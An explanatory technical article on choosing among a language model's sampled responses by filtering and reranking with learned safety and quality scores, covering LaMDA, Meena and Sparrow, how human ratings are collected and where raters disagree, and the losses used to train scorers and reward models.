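# Filtering and reranking language model outputs with learned quality and safety scores

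## Drawing several answers and choosing one

Filtering and reranking are two ways of choosing among a language model's responses to the same prompt. A system that uses both draws several candidates, discards those that a learned score marks as unacceptable, ranks the rest by other learned scores, and shows the user only the top one. *LaMDA* (2022), by Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, describes a Google dialogue model that works this way, with scores for safety and conversational quality learned from crowdworkers' ratings. Researchers now mostly study a simpler version called best-of-N sampling, in which the system draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. That score usually comes from a reward model, which gives each response a single number. Developers usually train the reward model on people's choices between responses.

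This method takes more computation because the system writes N responses to deliver one. But its builders can change what users receive without changing the generator, the model that writes the candidates.

### Why one prompt has many answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole response x₁…xₙ is the product of these steps:

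P(x₁…xₙ | prompt) = ∏ P(xᵢ | prompt, x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

The software around the model must then pick a token from each list. If it picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities, two runs on the same prompt soon diverge, because each choice changes the lists that follow. For example, a response that opens with "I love" is unlikely to end the same way as one that opens with "I never".

Temperature, written T, is one of two settings that control how much the runs differ. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by T before turning the scores into probabilities, so a lower T favors the more likely tokens and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, they become about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the software picks the most likely token every time, so all N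 candidates come out the same.

Top-k sampling, the other setting, keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws from those. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) explain that a cut like this is needed because tens of thousands of improbable tokens, each negligible alone, together have more probability than they should. If these tokens held just 1% of the probability at each step, a response of 100 tokens would have a 63% chance of containing at least one of them. But sometimes hundreds of next words would be reasonable and sometimes only two or three, so a fixed k can exclude good words at one step and allow bad ones at another.

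### What a filter does and what a ranking does

Filtering compares each candidate's score with a fixed threshold. Suppose a scorer, a model trained to predict how people would rate a response, gives four candidates probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40 of being safe. With a threshold of 0.90, the filter keeps the first two and discards the others. The filter checks each candidate separately, so it enforces a minimum score but does not rank the candidates that pass, and it may reject every candidate.

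How often all N candidates fail the filter depends on the prompt. If each draw has probability p of passing, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. With 16 candidates, this happens about once in 65,000 attempts when p = 0.5, but 19% of the time when p = 0.1. Prompts with a low p are the reason people wanted a filter, so the designer has to decide beforehand whether the system should respond to such a failure by drawing again, returning a stock reply, or declining to answer.

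Ranking compares the candidates with one another, so it always returns something, even when every candidate is terrible. Adding the same amount to every score leaves a ranking unchanged but could carry every candidate over a filter's threshold. A filter therefore needs accurate scores, at least near the threshold, while a ranking needs only the right order. In practice, it needs little more than the right winner. Shen, Sarkar and Och (2004) point out in *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation* that evaluation uses only the top-scored translation, so the order among the bad ones does not matter.

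LaMDA first filters candidate responses by predicted safety, then ranks the rest by a weighted sum of predicted quality ratings. If safety were just another term in that sum, a somewhat unsafe response could still win by being interesting enough. Filtering first prevents this, at least for responses that the scorer recognises as unsafe. Neither step improves the candidates themselves, so if none of the N candidates is good, the user does not get a good response.

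### Ranking by the model's own likelihood

Ranking responses by their probability under the model itself takes the least extra computation, because the generator has already computed that probability. Google's chatbot Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation, ranked its responses this way. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) calls the method sample-and-rank. The model draws N independent candidates at temperature T and returns the most probable one. The main experiments used N = 20 and T = 0.88.

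Choosing from 20 candidate responses instead of generating only one raised quality by about 10 points. The team measured quality as the average of two percentages, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged sensible and the share that they judged specific to the conversation. Increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 400 lowered sensibleness and raised specificity only a little.

Later changes to Meena had less to do with likelihood. Replacing the temperature of 0.88 with top-k sampling (k = 40, T = 1) raised the average from 72% to 74%. The earlier version began to repeat its own previous turns in about a third of conversations, so the team added a rule that discards any candidate sharing a long sequence of words with an earlier turn. The average rose to 79%, but this figure doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because the full version also used a separate classifier to remove potentially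 sensitive or toxic candidates. Meena therefore already had most of the later pipeline in 2020, with many draws, two filters and a ranking, although it still ranked candidates by the model's own likelihood rather than by predicted human ratings.

LaMDA's untuned baseline, the model before any training on ratings, used the same method. It drew 16 candidates by top-k sampling with k = 40 and returned the one with the best score, which Thoppilan and colleagues based on the candidate's log-likelihood and length. Length matters because log-likelihood is a sum of token log-probabilities, which are never positive, so each additional token tends to lower the total. A response of 10 tokens averaging −2 each totals −20, while one of 30 tokens averaging −1.5 totals −45. Ranking by total favors the short response, even though the model assigned its tokens lower log-probabilities on average. Dividing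 by the number of tokens, as the Meena team did for the scored examples in their paper, reverses the ranking.

### Why likely text need not be good text

Those scored examples show the weakness of likelihood. Adiwardana and colleagues asked Meena "Why do you like the ocean?" and generated responses in two ways. Sampling produced candidates about snorkelling, huge waves and a degree in marine biology in Hawaii, and the highest-scoring of the ten listed was at −12.98. The other method, beam search, keeps a fixed number of the likeliest partial responses at each step and so comes close to the likeliest response overall. Its top result was "Why don't you like the ocean?", at −1.70, followed by nine more, mostly variations on not liking the ocean but loving it. The lowest of these scored −3.31, so likelihood ranks all the dull replies above all the lively ones.

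Sample-and-rank works partly because 20 random draws rarely include the most likely responses. Drawing 400 gets closer to them, which could explain the drop in sensibleness, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

Models other than Meena show the same pattern. When Holtzman and colleagues ran beam search on GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019, one continuation got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. They traced such loops to a feedback effect in which each repetition of a phrase makes the model assign a higher probability to another repetition. Even in machine translation, where the source text leaves much less freedom, the most likely output can be unusable. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) cites Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that their translation model usually gave its highest probability to the empty string.

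The most probable outcome can be an unusual one, as a biased coin shows. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but we wouldn't expect to see it. Ordinary sequences contain about 40 tails, even though each of them is less likely than the run of heads. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose something similar for language. They measure the information in a text as its negative log-probability, and suggest that good text carries about as much information as human text does on average, while much more probable text carries too little. Their evidence, which they call preliminary, is that highly rated texts lie closer to this average than chance would predict.

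Likelihood is useful for filtering out gibberish, but it is a poor way to choose the best answer. For *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers rated responses from across a wide range of likelihoods on a five-point scale. Likelihood was a good proxy for quality overall, but maximising it gave worse responses, an effect the paper calls the likelihood trap. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) similarly reports that a decoding method that shifts probability towards already likely sequences gave less coherent and more repetitive text.

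Choosing the most probable answer is also nearly useless for safety, because a model trained to predict text from the web learns to predict the unsafe parts too. For example, the most likely reply to an insult may well be another insult.

### From likelihood to learned judgement

Choosing among several candidate outputs is older than chatbots. Parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, had long proposed several analyses with a probability for each. Collins and Koo, in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing* (2005), a fuller account of a method Collins introduced in 2000, added a second model to reorder these analyses. It combined the parser's log-likelihood with about 500,000 other features and raised accuracy on newspaper text (F-measure, which combines precision and recall) from 88.2% to 89.75%. Charniak and Johnson, in *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing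 and MaxEnt discriminative reranking* (2005), measured how much reranking could gain. Their parser's most probable analysis scored 89.7%, while always choosing the best of its 50 most probable analyses would have scored 96.8%. Their reranker reached 91.0%, achieving a little under a fifth of the possible improvement. Machine translation researchers applied the same method to longer lists. Shen and colleagues recount an earlier project that reranked 1,000 candidate translations per sentence and raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human reference translations, from 31.6% to 32.9%. Och, Gildea and colleagues, in *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation*, also combined many features into one score for choosing from such a list.

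These rerankers learned from sentences that linguists had parsed by hand or from reference translations. Conversation has no such answer key, since many different replies to the same remark can be good. The scorer has to learn from people's opinions of particular responses, as it did in an early system for booking travel by telephone. *SPoT* (Walker, Rambow and Rogati, 2001) generated up to 20 phrasings for each thing the system had to say, choosing almost at random among ways of joining clauses. Two judges rated the 1,868 phrasings from 1 to 5, and a ranking program learned from their averaged ratings. On items held out of training, the phrasings it chose averaged 4.56, compared with 2.76 for a random choice and 4.82 for the best phrasing available.

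That is a much larger share of the possible gain than in parsing, but the task was easier. The pool was small and uneven in quality, and for 97 of the 100 items it contained at least one good phrasing, rated 4 or more. The same judges supplied the training and test ratings. In a separate check with 60 people, Walker and colleagues found that the ranker's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the judges' favourites, and also from the output of a hand-written system that engineers had refined over a long period. The two judges had spent about three person-days on their ratings.

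LaMDA applied this idea to open conversation, with a neural network in place of the random phrase-builder and crowdworkers in place of the two judges. Its most distinctive feature was using the same model to write responses and score them. Thoppilan and colleagues trained the model to take a finished response and the name of an attribute, such as sensibleness, and predict the rating that people would give. Because the model has already processed the conversation and the response while writing, each score requires only a few more tokens.

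The alternative is a separate model that reads each finished candidate, as Meena's safety classifier and SPoT's ranker did. This model has to process the whole text from the beginning, but its developers can retrain or replace it without changing the generator, and they can give it information that the generator can't easily use. Collins and Koo made this last point about parsers. Adding a new kind of evidence to a parser meant redesigning the steps by which it built an analysis, while a reranker could take the evidence as one more feature.

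In either design, the score is a prediction of human judgement and can be wrong. The designer therefore has to start by deciding what to ask raters and collecting their answers, then train a scorer to predict them. The scorer has to be tested on responses it was not trained on, including whether about 90% of the responses it scores as 0.9 safe are safe. The designer can then set the filter's threshold and choose a rule for ranking the remaining responses. A stricter threshold lets through fewer unsafe responses but rejects more safe ones. Selecting too strongly on a flawed score tends to favour responses that the scorer overrates, so the designer also needs to limit the number of candidates and how strongly the selection rule favours high scores. Finally, the designer needs to test the finished system with people, ideally against the alternative of training the generator to write better responses.

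## Collecting human ratings of responses

A scorer learns the judgements recorded in its training labels, which depend on what people were asked, how many answered, and how the developers combined their answers. LaMDA is a useful example because Thoppilan and colleagues published both their instructions to raters and their counts. They collected separate labels for quality and safety.

### Sensible, specific and interesting

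To collect the quality labels, crowdworkers chatted with LaMDA about anything they liked for 14 to 30 turns, and other crowdworkers rated its replies. Raters first judged whether a reply was sensible, meaning reasonable in context and consistent with the conversation so far. They had to answer no if anything seemed off, including a factual mistake.

A model can score well on this question by giving only noncommittal replies. Adiwardana and colleagues, who devised the question for Meena, showed this with GenericBot, a simple program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a dialogue model from Microsoft. The Meena team therefore also asked whether each reply was specific to the conversation. GenericBot scored 0% and DialoGPT 39%, so DialoGPT had the higher average across the two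 questions, 51% to 35%.

A reply can be specific without saying much. If a user says "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" is not specific, because it would suit many other remarks, but "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" is. As models improved, Thoppilan and colleagues wanted a stricter test, so their third question was whether a reply was interesting, meaning that it would probably catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or that it was unexpected, witty or insightful. They give the example of someone asking how to throw a ball. Replying that you pick the ball up and then throw it is sensible and specific but unhelpful. A better reply would explain how to grip the ball, swing the arm and let go. The example fits the definition loosely, since clear instructions for throwing a ball are more useful than witty.

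Raters could answer yes, no or maybe, and were instructed to choose the negative answer when in doubt. If a rater did not answer yes to "sensible", the team skipped the questions for "specific" and "interesting" and recorded no for both. If a rater answered yes to "sensible" but not to "specific", the team recorded no for "interesting". Five people rated each reply, and it received a label if at least three of them answered yes.

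This order makes the later labels harder to get. Suppose two of the five raters find a reply confusing. It still counts as sensible by three votes to two, but those two raters are counted as voting no on specificity, so the other three must all vote yes. A reply that is funny but illogical to most raters can't count as interesting. The interestingness label therefore depends on all three qualities. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid rewarding entertaining nonsense, but a low interestingness score doesn't show that a reply was dull.

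Thoppilan and colleagues report 6,400 of these dialogues, with 121,000 turns according to their text and 61,000 according to a summary table, and do not explain the difference. The smaller figure averages 9.5 turns per dialogue, below the required minimum of 14, so it can't include both sides of the conversation and may count only LaMDA's replies. With five raters per reply, 61,000 replies would need about 305,000 answers to the first question alone.

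Raters often disagreed on such questions in the Meena experiments, where five people also judged each reply. Agreement averaged 76% on sensibleness and 66% on specificity. Raters would sometimes agree by chance, so Adiwardana and colleagues also give Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. They had found in pilot studies that more subjective questions lowered agreement, so raters would probably agree even less on interestingness.

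### Safety rules and attempts to break them

For safety, raters judged LaMDA's replies against a written list of objectives. The first group covers risks of harm, such as encouraging self-harm or explaining how to commit a violent assault. The second covers unjust treatment of people, including slurs and claims that one group is inferior to another. The third covers harmful misinformation and opinions likely to cause strong disagreement. The list is broad enough to rule out tax advice, gratuitous profanity and support for a political party, so an "unsafe" label can mean that a reply was dangerous or only that Google did not want its chatbot to give it.

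The people talking to LaMDA held three kinds of conversation. In natural conversations they could choose any topic, and in sensitive ones they chose a topic they considered controversial or uncomfortable. In adversarial conversations they tried to provoke an unsafe reply at every exchange. They stopped after five exchanges if they had succeeded by then, and moved on after ten if they had not. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that most participants found common problems rather than rare ones that might do severe damage.

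Three raters, drawn from a pool of 116 people in the United States, then judged each reply. A reply counted as safe only if, for every objective, at least two raters said it committed no violation. An answer of "maybe" counted against the reply, as it did in the quality ratings. Of 48,348 replies, 41,810 counted as safe and 6,538, or 13.5%, as unsafe. The team also labelled 5,570 replies as harmful, 2,560 as biased and 1,260 as misinformation. These add up to 9,390, which is more than the number of unsafe replies, so many replies must have fallen into more than one category. Since some participants were trying to provoke the model, the 13.5% is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use.

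If the team counted votes separately for each objective, as their wording suggests, a reply could pass even though most raters objected to it. Suppose one of three raters considers a reply harmful, another considers it biased, and the third sees no problem. Each objective then has two votes of "no violation", so the reply counts as safe.

Asking about one rule at a time avoids this. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, took this approach for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with 23 short rules, such as not making threats. They showed a participant one rule, asked that person to make Sparrow break it, and then asked whether it had. From the answers, developers can tell which rules a model breaks most often. LaMDA's raters also judged individual objectives, but as Glaese and colleagues point out, its developers did not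 use the separate labels to reduce or measure violations. Thoppilan and colleagues call their single safety score a key limitation. One advantage of LaMDA's procedure is that different people provoked the model and rated its responses. Sparrow's participants judged their own attempts, which might have inclined them to see success.

### What voting corrects

Voting removes mistakes that raters make separately. If each rater is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, three raters reach the right majority when all three are right or exactly two are:

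0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

For five raters, the chance that at least three are right is:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.942

Moving from three raters to five therefore cuts the share of wrong labels from 10.4% to 5.8% but takes two-thirds more work. LaMDA's developers used five raters for quality and three for safety, although a wrong safety label usually seems more serious.

Raters' mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose a tenth of the replies contain a false health claim that most people believe, so each rater judges only 20% of these replies correctly. If each rater judges 86.7% of the other replies correctly, their average accuracy is 80%. A majority vote of five raters will then be right about 98% of the time on the ordinary replies but only 6% of the time on those with false health claims, which is worse than a single rater. Overall accuracy is 89%, and adding more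 raters can't raise it above 90%. When raters are unanimous, the votes alone don't show whether they are all right or all believe the same false claim.

LaMDA's own data offers some evidence of shared judgements like this. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had the same 123 people in the United States rate each of 350 conversations from LaMDA's safety collection. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. A rater's verdict was unsafe if they answered yes to any of 16 safety questions, so raters who objected for different reasons still gave the same verdict. In-house trust and safety experts also labelled every conversation.

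The crowd's majority disagreed with the expert label on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert label was unsafe and the crowd's was safe, and in 4% it was the reverse. With 104 votes per conversation, careless mistakes should mostly cancel out, and there is no obvious reason why they would lean so far in one direction. The researchers chose the sample to include many unsafe examples, so the 34% does not apply to ordinary conversation. The disagreement also doesn't prove that the crowd was wrong. The experts write the guidelines that raters follow, so they know the policy better, but the public may not agree with it. Expert labels are the better target for a filter meant to enforce Google's rules, and crowd labels are better for one meant to keep out what users would find harmful.

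Hiring experts doesn't always produce consistent ratings. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a 2026 study of mental health chatbots, found that board-certified psychiatrists could not reliably agree on whether responses were therapeutically appropriate. The study attributes this to differences in their professional frameworks and values, which more careful rating would not remove.

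### Disagreement between groups of raters

Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine patterns of disagreement between crowdworkers, though they had reasons to expect some. According to the demographic survey, 56% of the participants who held the safety conversations were aged 25 to 34, none were 65 or over, and 91% had a degree. The 116 safety raters were more varied, but all came from the United States, and the team had written the objectives with American society in mind.

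Few datasets include enough information about raters to show how much their background matters. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets with both demographic and geographic information about raters. They grouped the raters' countries into cultural zones using a map based on the World Values Survey. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural zone helped to predict their ratings even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The effect was small, however. Adding cultural zone reduced the variation between raters by an average of 4.6% across all eight datasets, so most of the differences were between individuals in the same zone.

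A small average difference can still change the label on a borderline response. Saakyan and colleagues divided the cultural map into four quadrants and looked for items that exactly one quadrant would probably judge unsafe. For example, none of the eight raters from the quadrant with secular and self-expression values found an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church offensive, while all five from a more traditional quadrant did. Such items made up roughly 10% of most of the datasets, and 13.1% of a larger DICES collection rated by people in the United States and India. If the rater pool left out the quadrant that objected, these items would be labeled safe, and a filter trained on those labels would learn to let similar items through.

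The 10% figure depends on a low standard of evidence. The researchers counted an item if the probability that exactly one quadrant objected was above 0.5, and they accepted as few as three raters per quadrant. With three raters in each of two quadrants, an item would count if two people objected in one quadrant and nobody did in the other, because their method gives this result a probability of 0.64. When they required 0.7, the share of such items fell to about 3%. So 10% is closer to an upper estimate for these datasets than a firm count, although the researchers could also have missed some disagreements where a dataset had no raters from one quadrant.

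Other studies also find that group differences explain only part of the disagreement. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated panels of five raters judging prompts and the images a model generated from them. Out of about 1,000 prompt-image pairs in the dataset, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels flagged 24 to 28 as biased that other raters marked safe. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports low agreement on DICES, with an alpha of 0.24, but found that demographics predicted the ratings only weakly. Balancing a rater pool by age, gender and ethnicity would therefore leave much of the disagreement. Some of the remaining disagreement may be sincere and some careless, and Aroyo and colleagues say they can't fully separate the two.

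Language models are cheaper raters, but they don't solve this problem. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety labels. Saakyan and colleagues tried using small models to predict each quadrant's verdict. On the one dataset in the test with ratings from all four quadrants, the models did not consistently beat always answering "unsafe", though larger models might do better. A trained model was more useful for identifying items on which the quadrants might disagree, which developers could then send to a more varied group of people.

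### Ratings, comparisons and user behaviour

LaMDA's labels are absolute, because a rater judges one reply at a time. They also lose detail, because a reply that three of five raters call sensible gets the same label as one that all five call sensible. Keeping the number of yes votes would give six levels instead of two without requiring more ratings. Thoppilan and colleagues recognise a similar problem with safety, where a mildly offensive joke and instructions for an assault both receive a zero.

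A finer scale would record the difference, but people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, people scored items one at a time from 1 to 5. One rater's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. *SoliReward* (2025) cites similar trouble in rating generated videos, where one trial with a multi-level scale had a kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, below 0.1. It contrasts this with about 89% agreement on yes/no checklists, but the two figures are not comparable because the percentage includes agreement by chance. If 90% of the answers on a checklist are no, two people answering at random in that proportion will agree 82% of the time.

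Raters who choose the better of two responses don't need a common scale. In the aesthetic study, the correlation between each rater's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons, against 0.71 to 0.87 with individual scores. Comparisons also reveal differences that a scale misses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two responses from 1 to 5 and then choose between them. Annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with the same helpfulness score. Yes/no labels would produce even more ties than the five-point scale did.

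Pairwise comparison requires a rater to read two responses to make one choice. Comparing every pair among 16 candidates would take 120 comparisons, while rating each candidate once would take 16 judgements, so in practice developers compare only some of the pairs. A comparison also doesn't establish whether either response is acceptable. If both recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, the rater may simply choose the better-written one. Wang and colleagues partly dealt with this by letting annotators say that neither response was valid. Filtering requires absolute judgements, while reranking requires only an order, so it makes sense to collect both kinds of label. Glaese and colleagues did this for Sparrow, using choices between responses for helpfulness and yes/no judgements for its rules.

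People disagree about comparisons too. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of two summaries that each received 11 votes. In the data Wang and colleagues collected, agreement (kappa) was 0.489 before cleaning. They raised it to 0.878 by keeping the three most similar votes on each pair, dropping pairs where even those votes were far apart, and then dropping the 22% with no clear winner. Much of this improvement comes from removing disputed cases, so the higher figure is a poor measure of how often people agree. A scorer may also fail to learn that a case is disputed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored the two responses about as far apart on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every rater's label.

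The choice of format may matter less for training a scorer than these differences suggest. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and on comparisons of the same responses, then tested how accurately the models picked the better of two responses on a benchmark. The best model trained on ratings reached 93.0% accuracy, and the best trained on comparisons reached 92.7%. Training first on the ratings and then on the comparisons gave 93.7%. These results concern ranking, so they don't show that comparisons could replace absolute labels in a safety filter.

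Developers can also infer labels from what users do, such as whether they send another message, as the chatbot company Chai has done. Once a product has users, these labels cost very little and reflect the people it serves, who may be unlike crowdworkers. But behaviour is ambiguous. Users may stop writing because the answer was useless or because it solved their problem, and they may continue because they enjoy the conversation or because the model keeps misunderstanding them. Thoppilan and colleagues deliberately distinguished interestingness from a model's ability to keep users talking. Behaviour is a particularly poor guide to safety, because someone who asks for dangerous instructions may be pleased to receive them.

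## Training a model to predict the ratings

Developers rarely have enough ratings to train a scorer from scratch, so they take a language model that has already learned a lot about what text means and adjust it to produce ratings. For example, LaMDA's safety set contained fewer than 50,000 labelled replies, whereas the model had learned from 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and web text. Developers also have to decide whether the generator should be the scorer, and whether the scorer should give its rating immediately or write out its reasoning first.

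### Using the generator as the scorer

Thoppilan and colleagues wrote each rating as text so that a model could learn to rate replies by predicting the next token. A conversation that opened with "What's up?" and got the reply "not much" became the training string "What's up? RESPONSE not much. SENSIBLE 1". The first word in capitals marks where the reply starts, the second names the attribute, and the 1 is the crowdworkers' label. Other strings for the same reply ended in "INTERESTING 0" and "UNSAFE 0", where the 0 after "UNSAFE" is the good rating.

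Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors in predicting tokens, and developers can choose which tokens count. In these strings, only the rating at the end counts. If the reply counted too, the model would also learn to write the replies it was supposed to judge, including the unsafe ones. The LaMDA team taught the same model to write replies by training it on separate strings without ratings, in which only the reply counted.

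To score a new reply, the software adds the name of an attribute after it. The score is the model's probability that the next token is the desired rating. For example, if the model gives "1" a probability of 0.92 after "SENSIBLE", the sensibleness score is 0.92.

Scoring a reply requires processing only a few extra tokens. The model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so adding text at the end doesn't change the earlier results, and the software can reuse them. Suppose the conversation has 1,000 tokens, the reply has 50, and each attribute and its rating together take two. Scoring the reply for safety and the three kinds of quality adds eight tokens, while a separate model would have to process all 1,050.

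### The loss for yes/no labels

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the labels. The usual loss for yes/no labels is cross-entropy. If the scorer gives a response a probability p of being safe, the loss is:

−ln p, if people labelled the response safe

−ln(1 − p), if they labelled it unsafe

If the model predicts a probability of p = 0.9 that a response is safe, the loss is 0.105 if people labelled the response safe and 2.303 if they labelled it unsafe. LaMDA's training used the same loss, because a language model's usual loss on a token is −ln of the probability it assigned to the correct token.

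A scorer trained with cross-entropy minimizes its average loss by predicting the true frequency of each label. Suppose people label 80% of a certain type of response as safe. If the scorer gives each of these responses a 0.8 probability of being safe, its average loss on them is 0.500. The loss rises to 0.545 if it predicts 0.9, and to 0.929 if it predicts 0.99.

A scorer's probabilities reflect how common each label is in its training set, which may differ from how common it is in ordinary use. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained conventional scorers on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to problems. A balanced set prevents a scorer from doing well just by predicting the more common label, but it also shifts the probabilities. If 90% of ordinary responses are safe, a response that gets 0.5 from a scorer trained on a balanced set is about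 90% likely to be safe. The shift doesn't change the order of the responses, so it matters for a filter's threshold but not for a ranking.

### The loss for comparisons

When raters choose between two responses, neither response gets its own label. Developers usually train a separate reward model on these choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the common way to build one. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer. The original layer turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, and the new one turns that state into a single number. In LLaMA 7B, a model from Meta, the internal state is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the new layer computes a weighted sum of them. Training then adjusts these weights along with the rest of the model.

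Nobody gave the responses such numbers, so the model has to infer them from the choices. It usually does this with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, which assumes that the probability of choosing response A over response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The loss is the negative natural log of the probability that this formula gives to the rater's actual choice. If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.313, and training pushes the two scores further apart. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.313, and training pushes them closer together.

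Liu, Shi and Sun point out that adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5, so comparisons can only establish differences between scores. This is a bigger problem for a filter, because raters normally compare responses to the same prompt. A reward model could add 5 to all its scores for one prompt and subtract 5 from all its scores for another without changing the loss. A score of 2 could then belong to both the worst of several good answers to a question about cooking and the best of several terrible answers to a question about poisons.

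A preference score has no natural threshold for "good enough". The same network scores every prompt, which probably makes its scores somewhat comparable across prompts, but the loss does not require this.

### Sharing layers between the generator and its scorers

Glaese and colleagues trained two scorers for Sparrow, one on yes/no labels and the other on comparisons. Both started as copies of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model that also wrote Sparrow's replies. They froze the first 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers and trained only the last 16. Because the frozen layers are identical in every copy, the generator and both scorers can share them, so the three models together need 112 layers in memory instead of 240.

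This design saves more memory than computation. Sparrow's yes/no scorer, called the rule model, receives the conversation inside a template that begins with different words from the generator's prompt, so even the frozen layers have to process the conversation again. LaMDA avoids this by placing its attribute names after the reply.

The template ends by asking whether Sparrow followed a given rule, and training raises the probability of "Yes" or "No" according to the rater's answer. The probability of "No" is therefore the model's estimate of the probability that Sparrow broke the rule. Because the conversation comes before the rule, the software can process it once and reuse the results for all 23 rules. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 20 tokens per rule, the software processes 1,460 tokens instead of 23,460.

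Using one model for all the rules also helps when labels are scarce. Glaese and colleagues collected 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions, and 41% of these were violations. For the rule against sexual aggression, they collected 284 ratings with 13% violations, or about 37 examples. A classifier trained on those 284 ratings alone would have very little to learn from, while the rule model can also use the wording of the rule and what it has learned from other rules. They report that putting the rule in a question worked well with small amounts of data. Even so, training did not make Sparrow better at following some rules with few ratings, such as those against insults and stereotypes, which they suggest was partly due to the shortage of ratings.

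The second scorer, the preference model, learned from about 73,000 comparisons. Raters often chose among more than two responses, so the model uses an extended form of the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability of choosing a response is e raised to that response's score, divided by the sum of e raised to the score of each option.

Glaese and colleagues also added a distractor to each comparison, a random response taken from elsewhere in the data. Real candidates usually address the question, so without distractors the training data would contain few examples of an irrelevant answer being rejected. If the chosen response scores 2 and the other candidate and the distractor each score 1, the loss is 0.551. Lowering the distractor's score to −2 reduces the loss to 0.327, so training teaches the model to give irrelevant answers low scores.

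Another addition partly solves the threshold problem. Raters could mark every option in a comparison as bad. The team then calculated the loss as if the rater had chosen an extra option with a fixed score of 0. If two bad responses score 1.0 and 0.5, the extra option has a probability of 0.19, and the loss is 1.68. If they score −1.0 and −1.5, its probability is 0.63, and the loss is 0.46. Training therefore pushes the scores of bad responses below zero, whatever the prompt.

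Zero is still only a rough boundary between good and bad. The loss also includes a penalty that keeps the scores in each comparison centred on zero, so zero has to represent both an average response and a barely acceptable one. These two meanings conflict when all the candidates for a prompt are good. When only one of two responses is bad, the comparison records that it lost, but not whether its score should be below zero. The rule model is better suited to filtering because it learned from absolute judgements.

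### Scorers that write before they score

The scorers described so far output a score without first writing out any reasoning, which is difficult when the answer needs checking. Zhang and colleagues give an example from grade-school maths. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and gets Netflix for $10, plus two other services that normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for the pair. He saves $34, but a proposed solution overlooks the word "each" and arrives at $42. A conventional scorer gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. A scorer that first wrote out a check of each step identified the mistake and gave the solution a probability of 0.0015.

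The second scorer is a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before giving its score. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to check a solution step by step and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it was correct. The score is the average probability of "Yes" over 32 checks, since any single check may contain an error.

Zhang and colleagues had a language model write checks of maths solutions, then trained a scorer on the checks that reached the right verdict. Because a random guess would be right half the time, this filter alone would leave many poor checks, so they also gave the model a correct solution to consult while it wrote. The trained scorer had to work without one. When a 9-billion-parameter scorer chose among solutions from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of grade-school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

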